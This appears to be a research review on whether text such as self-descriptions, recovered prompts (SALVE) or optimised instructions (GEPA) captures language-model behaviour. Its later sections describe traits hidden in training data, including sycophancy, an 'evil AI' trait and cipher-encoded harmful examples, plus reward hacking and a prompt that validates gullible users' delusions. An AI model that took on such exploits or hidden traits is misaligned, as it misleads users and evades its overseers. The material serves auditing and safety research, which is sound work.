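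The descriptions even changed the choices of the models that wrote them. When each model had its own 500-word description in its prompt, the models' average fidelity to their usual choices fell from 0.979 to 0.918. A description of another model lowered it to 0.926, and an article about ocean currents lowered it only to 0.954. Grok was affected most, with a fidelity of 0.843 with its own description and 0.968 with the ocean article. Descriptions of about 100 words had no larger effect than unrelated prose.

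Adding an accurate self-description to a model's prompt can change its choices, even though the description only states how the model already chooses. A model that gives some weight to caution may give it more when its prompt begins with a paragraph about caution. Self-descriptions also contain rules. In one version, Gemma 4 31B wrote that it has no preferences, and with that text in its prompt it gave a usable answer in only 163 of 440 attempts. The researchers excluded that run from the averages, but milder forms of the same problem may have affected other runs. The unrelated prose they used for comparison contained neither rules nor first-person statements, so the comparison can't show which feature of the self-descriptions caused the extra disturbance.

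### Listing the author's choices

The researchers tested whether a prompt could control the receivers' choices by listing the author's answers to the 110 test questions in it. Fidelity rose to between 0.955 and 0.960 in the three groups, close to the level of a repeat run, and the author did no better with the list than a stranger did. This rules out the possibility that receivers ignored the descriptions because a prompt can't change their preferences. It shows only that the prompt can control the choices, because a model can copy listed answers without understanding the author.

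Listing the author's answers to other questions is more revealing. In the first attempt, showing receivers 30 to 90 of these answers made them less like the author, with gains between −0.06 and −0.09. This was partly because each line put the chosen option first, which led receivers to favour the first option. In one group, they chose it 63% of the time after seeing 30 examples, up from about 50%.

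The researchers then randomised the order and split the 110 questions in half. The prompt listed the author's answers to one half, and the receiver answered the other. The average gain was −0.008, with a 95% interval from −0.041 to +0.024, so a modest benefit remains possible.

Receivers given more than 50 of the author's real choices still didn't get closer to the author's answers on new questions, which weakens the case against the self-descriptions. The receivers may have failed to work out the pattern, or there may be little pattern to find because each preference is largely independent of the others. In the second case, no short text could specify the author's choices, however accurate its self-knowledge. Fitting a simple statistical model to half of an author's choices and predicting the other half would help to separate these explanations.

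Babu and colleagues also tested descriptions written from a record of choices. They gave a model's choices on 90 questions either to that model or to another one, and asked for a 500-word description of "another AI system". The model that made the choices then used each description as its own prompt. For the three models in this comparison, fidelity to their usual choices was almost the same with the other model's description (0.771) as with their own (0.781). The same models scored 0.904 with descriptions written without any record. Because the models didn't know when a record was their own, the comparison tests whether a model is better than another model at interpreting its own choices, and leaves open whether it can report on itself from within.

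### The optimised descriptions

The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 improve the 500-word descriptions of three models, separately for each of the other two models as receiver. In each round, Sonnet saw the current description, the described model's choices on 90 questions outside the test, and how often the receiver had matched each choice. It then rewrote the description without listing the questions. After five rounds, the researchers tested the version with the highest fidelity on the 90 questions, which could be the original.

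The average gain was −0.033, but this is weak evidence about optimised text because in five of the six pairs, none of the rewrites beat the original, so the "optimised" text was the author's unchanged description. Those five pairs averaged −0.019, almost the same as the −0.018 the same texts had scored the first time.

The sixth text was a real rewrite of Grok's description for DeepSeek. It scored 0.006 higher than the original on the 90 questions, but on the test it scored −0.104, while the original had scored +0.065. The search had replaced the only original 500-word description with a clearly positive result, and the improvement did not carry over to new questions.

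The choice of the 90 questions probably contributed to this. They had failed the screening for stability because too many models changed their answer when the options were swapped. DeepSeek's answers were tied on 30 of them, GLM's on 18 and Grok's on 12. The researchers recorded each tie as a preference for the first option, so the optimiser was trying to explain some preferences that didn't exist. But the screening was stricter than intended, and 40 of the 90 questions were stable for four of the six models used to screen them, so the data weren't all noise.

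The researchers later redid other parts of the study with stable questions. Descriptions that another model wrote from the author's record then scored 0.846 on the author, up from 0.771, though the number of questions had also changed. They did not rerun the optimiser, and they list a stronger search based on stable questions as future work. We can't conclude from one optimiser, run for five rounds on a poor signal, whether a better text exists. Other researchers have tested automatic prompt optimisation more fairly.

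### Descriptions of an assigned persona

To test whether receivers can use a description in ordinary prose at all, the researchers wrote three policies of about 150 words each, which gave the authors preferences that certainly had a short description. The "guardian" favours caution, human oversight and tradition; the "pioneer" favours autonomy, discovery and taking risks for large benefits; and the "ledger" favours whatever produces the most total welfare. DeepSeek, GLM and Grok each answered the questions with each policy in their system prompt. With the policy still in place, they described themselves in response to the same neutral request as before.

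These self-descriptions transferred well. On the 57 final test questions, they brought other models closer to the behaviour of the model that wrote them by 0.185 on average (95% interval 0.141 to 0.230). The original policy text achieved 0.198, so models lost little by putting the policy into their own words. The three models' ordinary self-descriptions had an average gain of −0.010 on the same questions.

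Receivers can therefore adopt preferences from a self-description placed in their prompt, without being given a list of answers. In this case the self-description also describes a known cause, because the researchers had put the policy in the prompt of the model that wrote it, and that model's choices changed as a result.

The experiment doesn't show that the models writing the descriptions had examined their own preferences, because each had been given the policy and could simply restate it. Babu and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the assigned preferences were much further from the receivers' usual ones. Under the generic prompt, the receivers' average fidelity to the assigned personas was about 0.68, which left far more room for improvement.

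Receivers given an assigned persona's description reached an average fidelity of about 0.86. These three models already had an average fidelity of 0.863 to each other's ordinary preferences before they received any description. Assigned-persona descriptions therefore raised fidelity from a much lower starting point to roughly the level at which ordinary descriptions start.

The policy text itself didn't do much better. Two models with the same policy in their prompts had an average fidelity of 0.87 to each other. The text left nothing out, since it was the instruction the author had followed, but the models made somewhat different choices. The figures are only roughly comparable, because the sets of preferences and questions differ. Still, they suggest that a short prose text often gets a model no closer than 0.87 to another. If so, even an excellent ordinary self-description might not improve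 on 0.863. DeepSeek and GLM did reach 0.947 with the guardian policy, perhaps because it settles more of the questions, so 0.87 isn't a fixed limit.

Two changes to the experiment would make the comparison fairer. Researchers could write policies that differ from a model's usual preferences only as much as two ordinary assistants' preferences differ from each other. They could also instil a policy by fine-tuning a model on choices alone, then ask it to describe itself with no policy in the prompt. If that description reproduced the behaviour in a second model, the first model must have put into words something it had learned. If the description failed but the original policy text still worked, the problem would be the description rather than the second model's ability to follow it.

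### Why a true description can fail to transfer

A correct description can still fail as a prompt because the model receiving it interprets it differently. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured such differences in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, using short written principles meant to explain why people preferred one answer to another. Six models judged which of two answers each principle favoured. When two models agreed that a principle applied, they picked the same answer about 72–73% of the time. A single model repeating the task picked the same answer 80.5% of the time, so the disagreement between models comes partly from randomness and partly from how each model understands the words.

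A list of values also leaves out how to combine them. Clifford and colleagues applied the same principles in two ways, by asking a model for an overall judgement and by counting how many principles favoured each answer. The results matched in only 73% of cases. Clearer principles raised this to 78%, but barely changed how often different models agreed on what a principle favoured. Many self-descriptions have the same gap. If a model writes that it values honesty and kindness, another model given that description has no guidance on which to choose when the two conflict.

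Broad ideals are especially open to interpretation. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), five models judged whether responses complied with written rules. For a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than 85% of the scenarios. Descriptions that models didn't write have similar problems. Zhou, Liu and colleagues found in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) that the effects of persona prompts can be "predictable without being portable" from one model to another.

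Differences in how models read a description can't be the whole explanation, because models also moved away from their usual choices when they received their own descriptions. But some true statements give the receiver nothing to act on, such as "Training rewarded shorter answers" about the invented short-answer model. Likewise, a model that correctly attributes its preferences to its training examples would give the receiver little help unless it also described what those examples favoured.

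A low transfer gain is evidence that a description isn't behaviourally sufficient, and much weaker evidence that it is false. It also doesn't settle whether the description is predictive. To test that, researchers could show the description to a second model and ask it to forecast the choices of the model that wrote it, as Mayne and colleagues did with explanations of single answers. Babu and colleagues came close to this when they told receivers to answer exactly as the described entity would. But those receivers were role-playing, and their own preferences could easily have influenced their answers where the description gave no guidance. A forecaster could fill the same gaps with what it knows about how other models tend to choose.

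## Can text optimisation recover the prompt behind a behaviour?

The text that Babu and colleagues searched for with an optimiser may not exist, because nobody had given their models a prompt containing the models' ordinary preferences. A fairer test produces a behaviour with a known prompt, hides the prompt, and checks whether a search can recover it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, ran this test on data in which a human reader cannot see the prompt's influence.

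### Traits hidden in numbers

The data comes from research on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through text that seems unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers give a model, the teacher, a system prompt telling it that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They ask it to continue lists of random numbers and discard any answer that contains anything else. They then fine-tune a copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of these answers without showing it the cat prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may name cats much more often than before.

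The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues trained student models on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before training, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training with a system prompt that introduced it as Qwen, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same prompt, but in at most 19.9% when the test prompt introduced it as ChatGPT. With the ChatGPT prompt in both training and testing, the figure was 97.9%. Llama 3.1 showed no effect. The researchers had trained these students through adapters, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead, so they concluded that it is an artefact of adapter training. The LessWrong post *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* disputes this, reporting experiments that found the effect with adapters of every size and with full training, given enough examples.

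When the teacher's trait comes from a prompt, subliminal learning is a special case of context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) proposed this because a long prompt takes up space and computing time in every conversation. As *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) explains, the teacher and student start as the same model and differ only in the text they are given. Developers normally distil a prompt using tasks that it is meant to help with. In subliminal learning the prompt is about cats and the tasks are about numbers, but the mathematics is the same. (*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a different account, based on activations.)

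### Why the true prompt fits best

Fine-tuning holds the system prompt fixed and changes the weights until the model gives the teacher's answers a high probability. Hu and colleagues hold the weights fixed and search for a system prompt that has this effect. The loss of a prompt *s* is

L(s) = average of −log p(y | x, s),

where *x* is a request, *y* is the teacher's answer, and *p* is the probability that the unchanged model would give that answer with *s* as its system prompt. A lower loss means that the prompt predicts the data better.

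On average, no prompt can have a lower loss than the teacher's own. For one request, let P(y) be the probability of each answer under the teacher's prompt and Q(y) its probability under a rival. The teacher's answers occur with probability P, so the rival's expected loss is

−Σ P(y) log Q(y) = −Σ P(y) log P(y) + Σ P(y) log [P(y) ÷ Q(y)].

The first term on the right is the entropy of the teacher's answers, which measures how random they are. It doesn't depend on the rival, and it equals the loss of the true prompt. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between P and Q, which is never negative and equals zero only when they are identical. The rival's loss is therefore always at least as high as the true prompt's.

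Suppose the cat prompt leads a teacher to continue a list with an even number 60% of the time and an odd number 40% of the time. Using natural logarithms, the true prompt's expected loss is

−0.6 log 0.6 − 0.4 log 0.4 = 0.673.

A rival prompt that implies equal odds does worse, with a loss of 0.693. So does one that exaggerates the bias to 70% and 30%, with a loss of 0.696.

This result is about averages over unlimited data. In a sample of only ten numbers, the equal-odds prompt would fit better than the true one whenever five or fewer were even, which would happen about 37% of the time. With thousands of numbers, it would almost never fit better. But a rival prompt that implied 59.9% even and 40.1% odd numbers would have an expected loss only 0.000002 above the minimum, and we could not reliably tell it apart from the true prompt even with 10,000 numbers.

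The true prompt is the only best answer if no other prompt gives exactly the same probabilities. To show that none does, Hu and colleagues extend a theorem about a model's activations to its next-word probabilities. The theorem, from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025), covers networks of the standard design built from smooth functions. If developers choose the starting weights at random from a continuous range and train the network for a finite number of steps, then with probability one, any two different inputs produce different final activations. Weight settings that give two prompts the same activations have zero probability of being chosen at random, and ordinary training steps do not move the weights onto them. A programmer could still create such a collision deliberately, for example by giving two words the same internal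 representation. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it treats prompts as strings of characters, so adding a full stop to "You love cats" makes a different prompt, just as changing "cats" to "owls" does. It also doesn't cover the size of the difference in loss. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) used small models that only predicted sequences made up of two symbols, so the researchers could score every possible prompt. Many prompts scored almost as well as the best one. When the researchers allowed longer prompts, the prompt that best fitted their sample was often some way from the true optimum.

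The number data also violates the theorem's assumption that the teacher samples from its full probability distribution. In practice, the teacher's settings exclude unlikely continuations and discourage repetition, and the researchers remove badly formatted answers. The proof is therefore a reason to try the search, but only an experiment can show whether it works.

### How SALVE searches

Text is hard to optimise because words can't change gradually. Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization), avoids this problem by starting with a soft prompt. A model converts each word or word fragment into a list of numbers before processing it. A soft prompt is a sequence of such lists that don't have to match real words, so an algorithm can adjust them freely. SALVE puts 128 of these lists where the system prompt normally goes and adjusts them step by step to lower the loss,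 without changing the model's weights.

A soft prompt is made of lists of numbers that people can't read, and replacing each list with the nearest real word doesn't reliably show what the prompt does. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained soft prompts to perform tasks such as judging whether a film review was positive, while also training them to stay close to an irrelevant text, such as the instructions for another task. When converted into the nearest words, the soft prompts overlapped with the irrelevant texts by 94% on average, yet they lost less than 2% of the accuracy they had without this constraint. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.9%. Someone reading the converted words could conclude that the prompt was for a different task.

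SALVE asks the model itself to put the soft prompt into words, a technique that earlier researchers had also applied to single learned words. With the soft prompt in place, the user's message says, "Reply with your system prompt and nothing else", and SALVE starts the model's answer with an opening quotation mark. The model often responds with a stock line such as "You are a helpful assistant", or repeats the request. SALVE therefore generates many answers and checks them against the data, one sentence at a time:

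1. It keeps four partial prompts, which start out empty, and has the model write 16 possible next sentences for each.
2. It puts each extended prompt into the model's system prompt as ordinary text, without the soft prompt, and measures the loss on 256 examples.
3. It keeps the four prompts with the lowest loss and repeats the process for up to 12 rounds.

SALVE tests up to 768 candidates and returns the text with the lowest loss from any round. Working sentence by sentence is efficient because a prompt's opening is usually a good indicator of the whole prompt's score.

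The search uses the soft prompt only to suggest wording, then scores each text without it. This scoring amounts to a plug-in test, but it measures how well the text predicts the teacher's numbers, not whether it makes the model express a love of cats.

Other attempts to verbalise soft prompts have had mixed results. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a separate model to translate soft prompts into text. The translations were relevant to the task but kept only 32% of the soft prompts' performance on average. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) used soft prompts to help models find objects in images. Text derived from the soft prompts scored 12.5 on its benchmark, but the same procedure scored 12.2 without them, so the soft prompts contributed very little. SALVE's soft prompts are less likely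 to be redundant in this way, because nothing obvious in the numbers would lead a model to write about cats.

### What SALVE recovered

Hu and colleagues made datasets from Qwen teacher models that favoured cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and ran SALVE five times on each dataset. Of the 20 recovered prompts, 18 named the right animal. One described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". When given a recovered prompt, the original model named the teacher's animal as its favourite 88% of the time on average.

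For comparison, the researchers ran several other search methods, and this table shows three of them. LARGO also has the model verbalise soft prompts, but it uses each text as the starting point for another soft prompt. GBDA searches for individual words and word fragments without requiring them to make sense. In the third method, GPT-5.4-mini reads examples and earlier scores, then proposes better prompts.

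| System prompt | Loss | Names the teacher's animal | Model prefers that animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's true prompt | 0.410 | – | 98% |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |
| LARGO | 0.445 | 17 of 20 | 80% |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| Qwen's default prompt | 0.516 | – | 5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini's proposals | 0.551 | 0 of 20 | 9% |

GBDA's strings show that a prompt can lower the loss substantially without reproducing the teacher's preference. Going from the default prompt to the true one lowers the loss by 0.106. SALVE achieved about 75% of that reduction and GBDA about 60%, but GBDA's strings hardly affected which animal the model preferred. They may have reproduced other effects of the teacher's prompt on the numbers. The strings contain a few hints of the prompt's meaning. The best one for the cat data includes "Animals" and "loving", but also "Bermuda" and "chocolates", and nobody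 could work out the teacher's instruction from it.

Readable text can also have a low loss and be wrong. On the owl data, LARGO's best-scoring prompt describes an assistant inspired by "the beauty and elegance of cats". LARGO's five owl prompts had an average loss of 0.457, so the best one achieved at least 60% of the possible reduction. It correctly describes affection for an animal but names the wrong animal. An auditor who didn't know the true prompt would probably believe this explanation, because it is fluent, specific and fairly well supported.

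However, a correct paraphrase can score badly. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) used the same objective to recover ordinary prompts from a model's answers. For the prompt "Name two ways to aerate soil", GPT-4 read the answers and suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which had a divergence of 19.4 from the true prompt. A garbled string that contained "aerate soil" and "két", the Hungarian word for "two", had a divergence of only 3.7. GPT-4's version has the right subject but leaves out the number of answers, which strongly affects what a model writes. The loss measures how closely a text reproduces the distribution of answers, which can depend more on small details of format than on the main idea.

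Hu and colleagues also tested an instruction that is visible in the data, which told the teacher to write only numbers made of the digits 6 and 7. The GPT-5.4-mini baseline and SALVE both recovered it in all five runs, so the baseline seems to have failed earlier because the animal preference was hidden. Lower loss again did not mean a closer match in behaviour. GPT-5.4-mini's prompts had an average loss of 0.429 and made the model follow the rule for 95% of its numbers. Another baseline, which produced garbled strings, had a lower loss of 0.334, but its prompts made the model follow the rule only 78% of the time.

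### Traits hidden in preference data

Number lists are an artificial case. Developers often train models on preference data, in which each example pairs a better response with a worse one. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* shows how to hide a trait in such data without writing anything new. Its method, Logit-Linear Selection, scores each existing pair by how much a trait prompt *s* increases a model's preference for the better response:

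w = [log p(better | s) − log p(worse | s)] − [log p(better) − log p(worse)].

If a model normally gives the better response twice the probability of the worse one, and a prompt about flattery raises that ratio to three, the score is log 3 − log 2, or about 0.41. Keeping only the highest-scoring pairs produces a dataset of examples that look ordinary but instil the trait in models trained on them. These effects carry over to models with different designs, whereas the effects of the number lists usually require the teacher and student to share a base model.

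Hu and colleagues used a small OLMo model to select 25,000 pairs from a pool of 740,000, once with a prompt about extreme sycophancy and once with a prompt about an evil AI that wants humans to suffer. They confirmed that training on the selected pairs increased the corresponding trait in other models. They then ran SALVE three times on each dataset with each of five models to search for prompts that made the model favour the better responses.

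To evaluate the recovered prompts, they had Claude Sonnet 5 read each one and make five guesses about how training on the data would change a model. They then used a separate call to the same model to judge whether any guess matched the hidden trait. They repeated this ten times for each prompt. The success rate averaged 62% for sycophancy and 74% for misalignment.

As a control, they ran SALVE on randomly chosen pairs. None of the 15 control prompts led to a correct guess of misalignment, and only two ever led to a guess of sycophancy. One of those two was empty, yet Claude still guessed sycophancy in four of its ten attempts. An auditor with five guesses and no information may well list a common flaw. The other controls scored too low for such guessing to explain the 62% average, but it is a reason not to rely on a single vague prompt.

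Individual runs varied a lot. One prompt from the sycophancy data included the instruction to "agree with every single thing I say", which is very close to the original prompt. Another, from the same data and model, included an instruction to be mean. Five of the 15 sycophancy prompts had success rates of 10% or less.

Some recovered prompts also contained invented details. One from the sycophancy data told the model to give only compliments, then added that it was "very judgmental about carbs". Another specified what percentage of replies should include cat pictures. The original prompt mentioned neither carbs nor cat pictures. The scoring doesn't penalise these inventions, and the prompt about carbs received a perfect score. Only one of five guesses has to be correct for the recovery to count as a success.

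A reader who doesn't know the original prompt would have trouble telling which parts to believe. Running SALVE several times would help, since a real trait should keep appearing, unlike a false detail such as the carbs. But some errors repeat because they come from the verbalising model. On the random pairs, two of the three prompts from an OLMo model described it as DeepSeek R1, a different company's model. Control runs on random data with the same model can expose such errors.

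The mathematical guarantee is also weaker for preference data. Hu and colleagues prove that the selection prompt minimises a modified version of the loss, but they do not show that it is the only prompt that does. The proof assumes that the same model selects the pairs and runs the search, which was true of only one of the five models they tested.

### When the cause was not a prompt

The argument for the true prompt applies only if there was one. Hu and colleagues tested the case without such a prompt by using steering to give teacher models a preference for an animal. Following *Subliminal Steering* (2026), they applied a learned vector while each teacher generated its number lists, and gave it no instruction about animals. They used nine animals and three models, and ran SALVE four times for each combination.

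Only 22 of the 108 recovered prompts named the animal. In another 36 runs, a third of the total, SALVE tested at least one text that named the animal but selected a different text with a lower loss, so a better search of the same kind would not have helped. In the remaining 50, no candidate mentioned the animal.

Even the count of 22 successes is generous, because a prompt only had to mention the animal to count. One prompt from a teacher that loved dogs asked whether all dogs should be spayed or neutered. Another asked for a sentence containing the words "dog, cat, owner, park, play". Neither mentions a love of dogs, and the second could just as easily have come from a teacher that loved cats.

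*Subliminal Steering* describes the opposite limitation. Its method, which tries to recover the steering vector from the data, works when steering produced the data but failed in preliminary tests when a prompt had produced it. Each method works best when the data has the kind of cause it assumes. SALVE always returns a text, so an auditor who doesn't know how a dataset was produced can't tell from SALVE's output alone whether a prompt was involved.

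Some causes may be hard to describe well in a prompt. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher had learned a skill in training, and students picked up part of it subliminally. On test questions involving counts larger than any in the teacher's training, one student answered 11.1% correctly, compared with 0.1% for the original model. Telling a model that it has a skill does not normally give it that skill. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a single prompt can express much less than a change to the weights, so a recovered prompt may capture only the most noticeable effect of the data.

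The invented short-answer model also belongs in this category, because no prompt generated its replies. SALVE might return "Be brief", but neither the loss nor the theorem would be evidence that such an instruction ever existed.

A text like that can still be useful. Hu and colleagues tried SALVE on attacks that hide harmful training data in a cipher. The attacker first teaches a model the cipher with innocent examples, then trains it on 317 encoded examples of harmful behaviour, which look meaningless to anyone without the key. No prompt generated this data either. They tested two models and four ciphers. For every combination, at least one of four runs returned a prompt that gave harmful instructions or referred to harmful topics, which would be enough to alert a developer. As a control, they ran the search on models that had not learned the cipher, and the resulting prompts were harmless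 in all but one case. However, the wording of the recovered prompts was a less reliable guide to the behaviour. The prompts recovered from one model, Gemma, were often statements about refusing harmful requests, although the examples showed a model complying with them.

### Does the text explain the student?

SALVE also recovered traits from data that had barely changed the student. Hu and colleagues repeated the animal experiment with four models, including two versions of Llama. They trained the students in the usual way, choosing the learning rate that changed each one's behaviour most. The two Llama students still changed very little, but SALVE reliably recovered prompts naming the animals from the data used to train them. These prompts would therefore be inaccurate descriptions of how the Llama students behaved.

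Hu and colleagues conclude that the data contains the trait but the usual training method often fails to transfer it. They tested this by making the training more like learning a new system prompt. In one version, they added 16 meaningless word fragments or some emojis to the student's system prompt during training and testing, which gave the training more places to store an instruction. In another, they trained only the table that converts words into lists of numbers. Both changes strengthened subliminal learning and made the Llama students adopt the animal preferences.

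These results support the researchers' account of subliminal learning, but they also show a limit on what a recovered prompt can explain. SALVE uses the dataset and the original model, not the student. It would give the same explanation for two students trained on the same numbers, one in the usual way and one with the added emojis, even if only one of them developed a preference for cats. The recovered prompt can faithfully explain the numbers, because a prompt about cats did produce them, but it is only a prediction about the student, which still has to be checked.

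When Hu and colleagues diluted the animal data with unrelated numbers, SALVE began to name the animal at about the same concentration at which Qwen students began to prefer it. In that experiment, SALVE's failure to recover the trait was a fairly good sign that the data would not affect the student. But the researchers had chosen a model and training settings known to transfer the preferences, so the match may not hold for other models.

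Even when the student adopts the trait, the recovered prompt may be wrong about when the trait appears. The student that Nief and colleagues trained with the Qwen prompt learned to prefer wolves, but this preference largely disappeared when its system prompt introduced it as ChatGPT. "You love wolves" would be a good account of the numbers this student was trained on, but it doesn't indicate that changing the model's name would largely remove the preference.

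## Can optimised instructions show what reward training teaches?

The short-answer model's replies came from training on a reward, not from a prompt. Another approach is therefore to have a search program try to write instructions that score highly on that reward, and then read those instructions.

This could help developers catch reward hacking, in which a model scores highly without solving the task as its developers intended. One program in *SimHack* (2026), written for a task about colouring a grid, returns fixed answers for three grid sizes and 0 for every other size, so it would pass any test that used only those three. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that recent frontier models still hack their rewards. Penalising the hacks that a monitor detects can teach the model to hack in ways that the monitor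 misses.

Developers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, though this reasoning can omit what drove the answer. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) add that models sometimes run without written reasoning, and that a quick decision, such as whether to flatter someone, may not need any. They also note that the reasoning appears only as tasks come up, so nobody can review all of a model's strategies in advance.

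Biddulph and Carroll propose optimising a model's instructions instead of its weights. They call this kind of method legible learning, because it stores what training has taught in a form that people can read. If optimisation finds an exploit that earns reward, the exploit should have to appear in the prompt.

### How GEPA improves a prompt

Their search method is GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, from *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025). One model, the executor, performs the task. A second, the optimiser, edits the executor's system prompt. The search works as follows:

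1. The executor attempts a small batch of training examples with the current prompt, and the reward function scores each reply.
2. The optimiser reads the prompt, the replies and the scores, diagnoses what went right or wrong, and writes a revised prompt.
3. The executor repeats the batch with the revised prompt. If the average score has not improved, GEPA discards the revision.
4. If it has improved, GEPA adds the revision to a pool and scores it on a separate set of examples.
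5. GEPA picks a prompt from the pool to revise next. When it has used up its budget of attempts, it returns the prompt with the best average score on the separate set.

In the last step, GEPA sometimes chooses a prompt other than the best so far. Suppose prompt A solves the first two of three problems, B solves only the third, and C solves only the first. GEPA drops C, because A solves the same problem and another. It then picks A with probability two thirds and B with probability one third, in proportion to the number of problems on which each is the best. B has a poor average, but it may contain an idea that A lacks. On four tasks, this rule raised a Qwen model's average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when the search always revised the best prompt so far.

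Prompts found this way can work as well as changes to the weights. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to raise a Qwen model's average score across six tasks from 45.2 to 54.9. Reinforcement learning raised the same model's average to 48.9 and used about six times as many attempts. It did better than GEPA on competition mathematics, scoring 38% against 32%.

GEPA can also pass on written feedback, such as a list of the criteria that a reply failed to meet. A developer would learn nothing new from a prompt that repeated those criteria. Biddulph and Carroll describe an optimiser that receives the examples, the replies and their rewards, and must infer from them what earns a high score.

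### Three rewards with loopholes

Biddulph and Carroll built three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In the first, a model answers multiple-choice exam questions, half of which include a hint that points to a wrong answer. The reward teaches it to follow the hint when there is one and to answer correctly otherwise.

In the second task, Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users bring up incorrect or speculative ideas, such as that their tiles are tracking them. Notes from earlier conversations show that some users follow AI advice without question and others check it. The reward favours agreeing with the trusting users, so a model earns more reward by working out who is gullible and encouraging their delusions.

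In the third, the model links words through common phrases, as in ROCK, ROLL, DICE ("rock and roll", "roll the dice"), and then criticises its own chain. Another model reads the criticism while grading the chain and may reject a link if the criticism mentions a flaw. The first model therefore does better by insisting that its work is correct.

The researchers compared executors using GEPA's prompts with models trained by reinforcement learning that exploited the reward about as often. They checked whether the prompts described the exploit and whether the trained models mentioned it in their written reasoning. A "significant majority" of the prompts that led to frequent exploitation described the exploit. The reward-trained models mentioned it less consistently on all three tasks.

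The contrast is clearest for Targeted Sycophancy. Under one optimised prompt, the executor first searches the user's history. If the user consults doctors or lawyers, it should take the stance "DEBUNK". If the user acts on advice "without review", it should take the stance "VALIDATE" and talk about security reports and quantum effects. The reasoning of the reward-trained models only sometimes showed that they did not believe the user's idea, and it very rarely mentioned treating users differently according to how trusting they were.

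The choice of tasks favours optimised prompts over written reasoning. Biddulph and Carroll picked exploits that a model can carry out without reasoning about them, because they expected written reasoning to be least informative there. They note that hacking in programming tasks usually shows up in the reasoning, since it takes planning. Reading an optimised prompt may have less of an advantage in such tasks.

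### Deleting the exploit

A readable prompt is also easy to edit. In a step they call sanitisation, Biddulph and Carroll had a model remove the parts of each optimised prompt that described the exploit and keep the rest. The exploit generally became less frequent and the flawed reward fell, while performance on the intended objective improved. Some of the remaining instructions were evidently useful for the task.

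Sanitisation is also a causal test, like deleting a line from any other system prompt. If removing a sentence that describes an exploit stops the exploit, that sentence faithfully explained the prompted model's behaviour.

However, the edit has to remove only the instruction that produces the exploit. Biddulph and Carroll illustrate sanitisation with a shortened version of the sycophancy prompt, which has separate guidelines for sceptics and believers. The sanitised version drops the believers' guidelines, but it also drops the label "Skeptic" from the others, so the model now tells every user that there is no scientific evidence for their idea. The exploit could disappear because the instruction to agree has gone or because the instruction to disagree now covers everyone. Removing only the believers' guidelines would separate these two explanations.

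Testing sentences one at a time can also mislead. If either of two sentences is enough to make the model follow hints, deleting just one doesn't change the behaviour, so neither appears to cause it. The researchers would have to delete combinations of sentences and compare the results with those from deleting unrelated text of the same length.

In some cases sanitisation reduced the exploit without eliminating it, because other wording still encouraged it. Examples of the behaviour can also encourage it, even when no sentence describes it. In the multiple-choice task, some hints were fake scripts that seemed to grade the answer. The sentence "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made the executor copy the script's answer more often. In the sycophancy task, a recommendation to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the executor support the user's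 beliefs with pseudoscience.

Biddulph and Carroll think a careful person could probably spot such leftovers, since each optimisation run produces only one prompt to inspect. But a reader who notices odd wording may still be unable to predict its effect. When Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, to find a prompt that made GPT-5 Mini worse at competition mathematics, it added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. The model's accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because it ended its replies with the answer placeholder instead of an actual answer.

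Developers can remove some exploits from weights too. Hu, Ward and colleagues confine what a model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of weights, which they delete after training. In their experiments with small models, this can also prevent hacks that the monitors don't detect. The method doesn't produce a description of the hack, so a developer still wouldn't know which flaw in the reward to fix.

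### What the prompts leave out

In two of the three tasks, no optimised prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. A better search might close the gap, but Biddulph and Carroll also suggest that some strategies are hard to express in words.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, provide evidence for the second explanation. They trained soft prompts of 256 learned vectors on the correct answers of reward-trained models, then gave these prompts to the versions of those models from before reward training. In 22 of 23 tests on mathematics, programming and computer tasks, the soft prompt recovered at least 90% of the improvement from reward training.

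Written instructions did far worse than the soft prompt. For one mathematics model, the soft prompt closed 86.8% of the gap in Kullback–Leibler divergence between the untrained and the trained model, mainly by making the model check its intermediate results. Written instructions with the same intent closed at most 2.1%. "Check your intermediate results" may be a fair description of what the trained model learned, but putting it in the prompt does little to make the untrained model behave like the trained one. Other wording might work better.

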